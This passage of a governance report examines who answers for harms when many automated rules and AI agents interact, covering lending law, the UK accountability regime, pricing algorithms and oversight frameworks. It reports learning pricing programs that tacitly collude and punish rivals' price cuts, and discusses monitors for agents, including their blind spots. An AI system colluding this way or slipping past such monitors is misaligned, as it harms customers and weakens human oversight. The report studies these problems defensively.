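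This suits distributed decisions well, but a claimant usually has to identify the practice that caused the disparity. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes an exception in employment cases when the employee shows that the elements of an employer's decision process can't be separated for analysis. The employee may then challenge the process as one practice, which could cover a chain of scores in which each feeds the next. An employer with readable rules might reply that its steps can be separated, so the employee must show which one caused the disparity. Good records can therefore make the employee's task harder, although they also supply the evidence needed for it.

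On 21 July 2026, a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau maintains that the statute covers only intentional discrimination. A neutral criterion can still be unlawful if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people. The rule reverses the position for distributed decisions, which tend to be made without such intent. For example, four teams may each tune a cutoff for their own purpose without any of them intending to discriminate.

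The change may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May, but they didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed in October.

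Other laws still allow disparate impact claims. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other housing credit, although the federal housing department has proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, including the courier's, NCLC points to state law. New Jersey adopted broad rules in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop them, according to *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* (Lee, 2026). The same lending process could therefore be open to challenge in some states but not others.

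### Naming a person

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime establishes in advance which individual must answer for each part of a financial firm. It grew out of the 2008 banking crisis. A parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, which closely matches the problem of many hands.

The regime began with banks in March 2016 and reached most other financial firms in December 2019. Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can act against the manager, but must show that they didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime started.

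The most relevant case is the bank TSB's move to a new computer platform in April 2018, when many customers lost access to their accounts. A sister company, SABIS, ran the platform and relied on many subcontractors. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had relied on SABIS's assurance that it was ready without making sure that the bank adequately examined the basis for that assurance. He was responsible for overseeing the work TSB had given to another company, even though he hadn't caused the technical faults.

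Few such cases exist, and the other prominent one is from 2018, when regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence because firms have an interest in telling their regulator that the regime works. The small number of fines could mean that managers now take more care or that cases are hard to prove, and neither the fines nor the survey is enough to tell which.

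If the invented lender were British, the regime would make it hard for everyone to treat the link between the document check and the fraud model as someone else's job, because a manager responsible for lending would have to show what they had done about it. But the regime covers only the financial sector, and it assigns responsibility only within each firm. X, Y and Z sell health software, so it wouldn't apply to them. Even if it did, each would have a named manager for its own agent, but no manager would be responsible for the combination. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI also assigns responsibility only within each firm. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how the code allocates risk oversight, ownership, support and assurance inside one provider.

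### Pricing algorithms

In all of these examples, someone has suffered a harm that the law recognises. Pricing algorithms are a harder case because several firms' rules can together produce a harmful result without anyone breaking the law.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) simulates firms that let learning programs set their prices. In the basic version, two firms sell competing products, and each firm's program chooses one of 15 prices in every period.

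1. Each program sees both firms' prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices each, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations.
2. For every price in every situation, the program keeps an estimate of long-run profit, 3,375 estimates in all.
3. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random, often at the start and less and less later on.
4. It sees how much profit it made, updates the estimate and repeats.

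The programs can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate. The researchers measured the result by how far profits rose above the competitive level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the firms earn as much as a perfect cartel. With two firms, the gain was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. In one representative setting, it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

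To check whether the high prices were only a result of the programs learning badly, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both raised their prices back towards the old level. The response usually made the first cut unprofitable. Cartels discipline members that cheat in the same way, and the programs had learned to do this by trial and error.

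The simulated market was simple and stable, and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. If they set one price a day, 500,000 periods would take nearly 1,400 years. Firms could shorten this by training programs in simulation first, but those programs would then face rivals' programs that had learned elsewhere. There is some supporting evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied pricing software at German petrol stations. They couldn't observe the software, so they inferred which stations had adopted it from changes in how the stations set prices, and they also had to infer what it was doing. Where two stations competed, margins rose only after both appeared to have adopted it.

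Customers pay more in such a market, but cartel law requires an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and EU law similarly covers agreements and concerted practices. A firm that watches its rival's prices and decides by itself not to undercut them breaks neither law. A practical reason for this is that courts can order firms to stop meeting or exchanging plans, but they can't sensibly order a firm to set prices as if it didn't know what its competitors charge.

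California's AB 316 makes no difference here. It stops a firm from blaming its algorithm for a harm, but that helps the customer only if the firm has broken another law.

In *RealPage*, competing landlords used the same company's software, which recommended rents using their confidential lease data. The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. Their theory didn't require the landlords to have met, because each had given its data to RealPage knowing that others were doing the same. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and to train its models on such data only if the data was at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that had discouraged landlords from lowering rents and to accept a monitor. It paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing.

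The settlement addresses the use of shared data, so it offers little guidance on algorithms that use only public prices. In 2025, a federal appeals court in *Gibson v. Cendyn* rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels didn't receive one another's confidential information through it and remained free to ignore its recommendations. The court found that separate licences of this kind didn't restrain trade under Section 1.

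California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, goes somewhat further. It defines a *common pricing algorithm* as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, even public data, to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans doing so while coercing another person to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. The coercion rule can apply to a software company that pressures its customers, even without proof that the customers agreed with one another. AB 325 also makes it easier to begin a lawsuit under the state's main competition law. A claimant must describe a plausible conspiracy but doesn't have to rule out at the start that the firms acted independently.

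Calvano and colleagues' programs would probably escape both rules. Each firm could build its own program, so there would be no common algorithm, and nobody would have conspired with or coerced anyone. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed prohibiting certain pricing algorithms, whether or not their owners agreed on anything. An authority could feed a program invented market data and test whether it punishes a rival's price cut.

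But firms in ordinary competition also cut prices in response to a rival's cut. To tell the two apart, the authority would need to know whether the response served to bring prices back up, which depends partly on how the rival's program reacts. The authority would therefore have to test the programs together, although each firm controls only its own and may change it the following week.

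## Which controls and governance frameworks make someone answerable in advance?

Courts usually decide who must answer for a harm after it has happened. An organisation can settle much of this beforehand by giving someone the duty to prevent a type of harm and the means to do so. In this section, responsibility means a moral duty of this kind, though an employer or a regulator may also enforce it.

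### Six controls for one lender

The invented lender could have found its problem with blurred payslips before the courier applied. It could have started with a register of every rule that affects an application and who can change each one.

| Rule | Setting | Who can change it | What uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 0.90 | Vendor's engineer | Fraud model |
| Fraud cutoff | 0.70 | Head of fraud | Credit model |
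| Credit cutoff | 8% | Head of credit | Loan decisions |
| Collections queue | Money recovered per call | Second vendor | Default records, then the credit model |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly advises organisations to give each AI agent its own identity, tie it to an accountable party, and track all the identities centrally. The accountable party can be a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The lender would do better to name a person, since a regulator can't question software, and people in a department can each say that a colleague handles the matter.

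The last column of the register begins a map of dependencies. It shows that the document check feeds the fraud model, and that the collections queue influences the credit model through the default records. Someone then has to ask whether the people at both ends of each link understand it the same way. At the lender they don't, because the vendor uses its mark to mean "we couldn't read this", while the fraud model treats it as a sign of forgery.

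Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which one agent fills in a form for the next instead of writing free text. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but doesn't say where the traveller is starting from. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form, the empty departure airport field would have stopped the booking. The lender already has a structured field, but it uses the same value for a blurred photograph and a suspected forgery. Adding a reason to that field would let the fraud team treat the two cases differently.

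The third control is a limit on the outcomes that the rules produce together. Suppose the lender decides that no more than 5% of the people it refuses after an "unverified" mark should turn out to qualify once they send a clear photograph. A named person should sign that figure, because it is a judgement about how many wrong refusals are acceptable.

To monitor this limit, staff invite 200 such applicants each month to send a new photograph, then rerun their applications. If 24 now qualify, the rate is 12%. This is a low estimate because it counts everyone who doesn't reply as unqualified. The figures the vendors and teams already track could all look normal in the same month.

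A stop rule sets in advance what will happen when the rate passes 5%, so nobody has to win an argument before anything changes. The fraud model might stop using the mark that day. If the rate is still too high after a month, the lender might stop refusing "unverified" applicants automatically and send them to staff. That works only if the staff have time. If 150 cases arrive each day and staff can read 40, the backlog grows by 110 cases a day, and it would be better to ask applicants for a second photograph.

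A stop rule also needs a safe default. IMDA suggests blocking an agent's action when the person who should approve it can't be reached. This makes sense for an outgoing payment, but a lender that blocks loans this way will turn down the applicants it meant to protect.

The last control is an owner with authority over the whole process. The head of fraud may object that dropping the mark will let more forgeries through, and may be right. The owner has to weigh those losses against the wrong refusals, and be able to direct both teams and change how the lender uses its vendors' results. At the lender, the obvious owner is the head of lending.

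### A nine-part minimum

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a similar but longer set of controls for financial firms that use groups of agents in important decisions. They describe nine parts as the minimum:

1. a register of agents, with their owners, versions and purposes
2. a table of what each agent may do, by tool, type of data and country
3. a map of how agents depend on one another, including shared models and shared feedback
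4. operating rules that say when a joint outcome must go to a person
5. monitors for fairness and other outcomes across all the agents
6. records of agents' actions as they happen, including attempts to exceed their permissions
7. a graduated response, from closer monitoring to reduced permissions, isolation and shutdown
8. a procedure that turns incidents and near misses into changes to the rules
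9. regular exercises that keep human overseers competent.

The table of permissions and the map are both necessary. The table would list an acceptable permission for each of the two agents that can together post a bank card to a stranger, and only the map would show the connection between them.

The exercises are meant to address loss of skill. A credit analyst who hasn't assessed an application for years may be unable to tell whether an agent has assessed one well. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose measuring people's competence before automating their work, then testing them periodically on realistic cases. If the lender included cases with known errors, it would also learn whether its reviewers were reading the applications or just approving them.

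Nobody has yet shown that the nine parts work in production. The proposal depends on important actions passing through a point where software can block them, so it would miss an employee who copies a list of refusals into a spreadsheet and acts on that. It also requires that harms be measurable and that alarms come early enough to act on. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose trials that would count false alarms, delays to customers and lost business as well as violations. They warn that a firm could produce all the right documents without having real control, and that a bank testing its own design has an incentive to find that it works.

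They want every joint outcome to lead back to a named human role, but their table mostly makes groups accountable, such as "board and senior management" or "business and risk control". The only individual post it makes accountable is the chief risk officer, with a risk committee as the alternative. A bank that copied the table without naming people could recreate the problem of many hands.

### Finding unsafe interactions

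A limit helps only with harms that someone has anticipated. The lender could test for blurred photographs because the courier's case revealed that problem, but it also needs a way to look for problems nobody has seen yet.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for this. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) explains its theory, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues count system-theoretic accident modelling among the ideas they build on. With many older methods, analysts identify which part could break and what would follow. Leveson treats safety as a matter of control, so analysts using STPA also look for working parts that give one another unsafe instructions.

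The probable cause of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example. When the lander's legs unfolded, the jolt made the touchdown sensors signal briefly, which engineers knew could happen. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The sensors and the software both worked as designed.

An analyst using STPA works in four steps:

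1. Decide which losses matter and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back.
3. Take each instruction and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why someone or something might give it in those circumstances.

In the third step, the analyst looks for four kinds of unsafe instruction. The lender has an example of each.

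| How an instruction can be unsafe | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The document check doesn't ask for a second photograph |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The fraud model raises a score because of a blur |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The credit team retrains its model before staff have called the borrowers at the bottom of the queue |
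| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The "unverified" mark stays on the file after a clear photograph arrives |

The fourth step leads to the different meanings of "unverified". In STPA's terms, the fraud model has a faulty *process model*, a wrong picture of what it is judging. The remedy is to require the document check to pass its reason to the fraud model. Making either model more accurate at its own task wouldn't supply that reason.

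In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company. He found it could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. This is evidence that STPA can be used on AI, but one worked case doesn't show that it reduces accidents.

STPA also depends on the analyst's diagram. If nobody knows that the collections queue influences the credit model, nobody will draw the link or ask when it is unsafe. The method doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the lender may have to decide which scenarios in a long list deserve a limit.

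### Comparing what happens with what should happen

Even a careful analysis will miss some harms, so a lender may want a general alarm for unusual behaviour. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose one that they call M₂. It compares the mix of decisions that all the agents make together with the mix that the firm expects:

M₂ = 1 − (divergence between observed and expected shares) / log 2

The divergence is Jensen–Shannon, a standard measure of how much two sets of shares differ. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2 when they have no outcome in common, so M₂ runs from 1 for a perfect match to 0 for no overlap.

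Suppose the lender expects to approve 60% of applications, send 10% to a person and refuse 30%. One week it approves 50%, sends 10% to a person and refuses 40%. M₂ falls only from 1 to about 0.992, although one applicant in ten has had a different result. An alarm fixed at 0.95 would not go off, so the lender has to measure how much M₂ normally varies and set the alarm accordingly.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested M₂ in a simulation with eight types of action, one of them prohibited. In each of 200 runs, a monitor saw 400 decisions at every step. Half the runs were normal. In the other half, the agents first changed how often they took the permitted actions, and 70 steps later began to take the prohibited one more often. A violation occurred when the prohibited action reached 10% of decisions.

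M₂ gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for a simpler monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The researchers set both monitors to raise false alarms in at most 5% of normal runs.

Most of that advantage came from the design of the test. For 70 steps, M₂ had changes to detect while the other monitor had nothing to count. If agents went straight to the prohibited action, M₂ would lose this head start. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this and call for comparing M₂ with simpler statistical tests for drift on real systems. Without those comparisons, the result shows only that M₂ can give an early warning when harmless-looking changes precede the prohibited action.

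M₂ can also miss a harm completely if the overall shares stay the same. Suppose half the lender's applicants have long credit histories and half have thin files, and the lender expects to approve 60% of each group. If it then approves 80% of applicants with long histories and 40% of those with thin files, the overall approval rate is still 60%, so M₂ stays at exactly 1.

If the lender monitors the two groups' approvals and refusals as four separate outcomes, M₂ falls to about 0.97. But someone must first decide that thin files matter, and the lender must record which applicants have them. The expected shares can also hide a harm if the lender bases them on last year's decisions and those were already unfair, because a score near 1 then means that the unfairness is continuing.

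### Correcting agents automatically

After an alarm, someone still has to find the source of the problem and fix it. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tests software that handles detection, tracing and correction while a multi-agent system (MAS) is running. The software records what the agents do, looks for a shift towards breaking a stated rule, estimates which agents contributed most, and then penalises them or overrides some of their choices.

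Alqithami used two simulated games. In one, agents share a limited resource and break the rule by taking close to the maximum amount. In the other, they pay into a common fund and break the rule by contributing too little. The main experiment compared the full framework with other methods across 324 combinations of settings and 87,480 runs, each with 10, 50 or 100 agents. In some runs, 5% or 10% of the agents were malicious.

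Compared with ordinary training, the framework reduced rule-breaking in 96% of the combinations, with a median reduction of 11.9%, and hardly changed the total benefit to the agents. It took a median of 71 steps to raise an alarm after malicious agents became active. When 10% of agents were malicious and the framework produced a ranking, the agent it ranked as most responsible was malicious 97% of the time.

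The results for 50 agents sharing a resource show which parts mattered.

| Method | Share of interactions that broke the rule | Inequality of shares (0 is equal) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.4% | 0.141 |
| Full framework | 62.6% | 0.156 |
| Overrides without penalties | 62.7% | 0.156 |
| Framework without attribution | 75.4% | 0.141 |
| Fixed limit on what agents can take | 0% | 0.103 |

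Nearly all the improvement came from overriding particular agents' choices. The penalties added almost nothing. Without attribution, the framework did no better than ordinary training. Even with the full framework, most interactions broke the rule, and the agents' shares became slightly less equal.

The fixed limit did better on both measures and produced a higher total benefit. Alqithami includes it as an ideal for comparison and points out that it doesn't identify who caused a problem. The limit's results still suggest that an organisation should block any forbidden action it can specify in advance. IMDA similarly favours controls that make an action impossible over instructions telling an agent not to take it. Blocking actions doesn't help much with the courier, because refusing an application with a 9% risk of default isn't a forbidden action.

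The framework's advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 500 agents, it reduced rule-breaking by only 1.5% when no agents were malicious and 4.1% when 5% were. Alqithami designed the framework to keep tamper-evident records, but the simulation used a plain log, so it didn't test that feature.

"Accountability" here is narrower than in Bovens's sense. The software estimates causal responsibility and changes what programs do, without requiring any person to explain anything to a forum. It could give the lender's head of lending evidence and a faster way to act, but it couldn't answer to a regulator in that person's place.

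### What the public frameworks ask for

Singapore's framework assigns duties more specifically than the other two public frameworks here. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA makes senior leaders responsible for deciding what agents may be used for, product teams for building, testing and monitoring them, security teams for looking for attacks, and users for following the rules and reporting problems. Organisations should use contracts to divide duties with their suppliers. If a supplier can't provide adequate security or logs, the organisation should use another product or give the agent less to do.

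PwC Singapore's entry in the framework describes three agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the system is used responsibly and has proper human oversight, while other people assess risks, build the software and approve each draft. This is a useful model of ownership, but the stakes are low and a person checks every result.

IMDA also asks organisations to check whether human oversight is working. They can track how often people reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who accepts everything within seconds may not be evaluating the proposals, but a low rejection rate can also mean that the agent's proposals are good.

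Organisations should test agents together as well as separately, and review any change to a model or its permissions. But the framework focuses on generative AI agents. An organisation that applied it only to those agents would leave out the lender's cutoffs of 0.70 and 8%, which can equally produce a bad joint outcome.

The US programme is at an earlier stage. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a February outline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes plans to support voluntary guidelines, common protocols for agents, and research on how agents can prove their identity. It doesn't call for organisations to name an owner or set a limit on joint outcomes. Reliable agent identities would have helped the patient who got a double dose from her dispenser to trace the agents involved, but they wouldn't have established which of the three companies had a duty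 to spot the duplicate.

Australia's report, by Reid and colleagues, analyses how four ordinary governance practices come under strain when agents interact, but it does not set rules.

| Practice | What makes it harder |
|---|---|
| Attribution, or finding the cause | The information is split among agents, and no single record contains all of it |
| Authorisation | An agent assumes that a request from another agent has approval |
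| Oversight | Agents act faster than people can review |
| Evaluation | Tests of single agents miss behaviour that arises between them |

Within one organisation, the same people can address all four. They can log each agent's inputs and how it interpreted them, recheck permissions at every handoff, and compare the final result with what the user originally wanted. When several organisations share a system, each can do this for its own agents but needs the others to agree on common records and rules. In open environments, an organisation may have to treat an unknown agent's request as unverified and limit what its own agent can do in response.

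IMDA suggests that agents could monitor other agents, but Reid and colleagues also give a reason for caution. In research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may therefore miss the errors that matter most. Using a different model should help, but this finding suggests the two still won't be fully independent.

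| Framework | Status | Who has to act | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Voluntary guidance | The organisation using the agents, with its suppliers | List of agents and permissions, joint tests, logs, rates of human rejection |
| NIST | Programme to develop voluntary standards | Industry, standards bodies and researchers | Eventually, proof of which agent acted |
| Reid and colleagues | Advice to government and organisations | One organisation, a group or public bodies, depending on the tier | Records of handoffs and how agents interpreted them |
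| De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues | Untested research proposal | Business, risk and audit teams, under the board | Permission history, monitor readings, record of interventions |

A firm could follow any of these frameworks and still have nobody who can change the whole process. IMDA comes closest to preventing this through PwC's example, but it doesn't require every firm to have a single owner for the whole process.

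### Does naming an owner create a scapegoat?

The obvious objection to naming one person is that it gives the organisation someone to dismiss when things go wrong. A board could design a moral crumple zone in advance by appointing a middle manager as "AI owner", leaving every important decision with other people, and blaming the manager after a scandal.

The usual view is that a role that makes someone responsible must also give them authority, information and capacity. Suppose a lender makes Priya, a risk manager, responsible for wrongful loan refusals. If she lacks any of the three, part of the responsibility belongs to someone else.

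| What Priya lacks | What happens | Who else should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She asks the head of fraud to drop the "unverified" mark, and he refuses | The executive who gave her the duty without the power |
| Information | The document vendor won't share its confidence scores | Whoever signed a contract without access to them |
| Capacity | She receives 900 alerts a month and can investigate 100 | Whoever set her staffing |

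The lender can check whether Priya has the authority her title implies before anything goes wrong. It could ask her to switch off the mark in a drill and time how long it takes. If she needs three signatures and six weeks, she doesn't have that authority. The lender could also require her to report in writing what she lacks, and require an executive to reply. After a failure, an investigator could then see whether she had kept quiet or had asked for help and not received it.

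Capacity is the easiest of the three to overlook. Before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests, Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10%. An owner has a better chance of answering for a system whose designers limited its work to what people can supervise.

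Even a well-equipped owner may be blamed too much, since the public will probably remember a name more easily than a table of duties. Naming an owner could also make others careless. The fraud team might stop asking how its scores affect applicants because that is now Priya's job. The people who maintain each rule should therefore stay responsible for it, while Priya answers for the connections between the rules and for the joint limit.

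She also needs some independence. If her bonus depends on the number of loans, she has a reason not to stop the process. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues separate the people who run the agents from those who challenge the measurements, and keep the auditors separate from both groups. This protects against a self-interested owner, as long as the extra teams don't have to agree before anyone can stop a harm.

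### Where no owner can reach the whole

Even if the ten rival lenders that all stop lending in one town each adopted every control in this section, the town would still lose access to credit, because each owner could change only one lender's rules.

A shared body would need data from all ten lenders, a limit on their joint outcome and the power to act when they exceed it. For example, the lenders might report new business loans by district every week. If the total in a district fell by 40% in a month, the body could require them to withdraw over six months instead of all at once. A regulator would suit this role better than a group of lenders, because rivals who agree on when to lend may break competition law. The regulator would have to avoid forcing lenders to make loans that are unlikely to be repaid.

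The five-second trading pause in the Flash Crash worked because one exchange ran the market for the E-Mini and could stop everyone at once. The directory where firm X's agent found firm Y's could play a similar role for the home-care agents. The company that runs it could refuse to list agents that ignore notes, require a common case number in every log, and make each firm name someone to contact. These rules would give the company some authority over every agent it lists, but none over agents that find one another elsewhere.

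Without such a body, an organisation can only narrow what its own agents do. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, by default restricts agents that come with outside software to that software, because their behaviour across platforms may not have been fully tested. Similarly, X could let its agent hire only agents that X has tested together with its own. Its customers would have less choice, but X could then answer for the combination.
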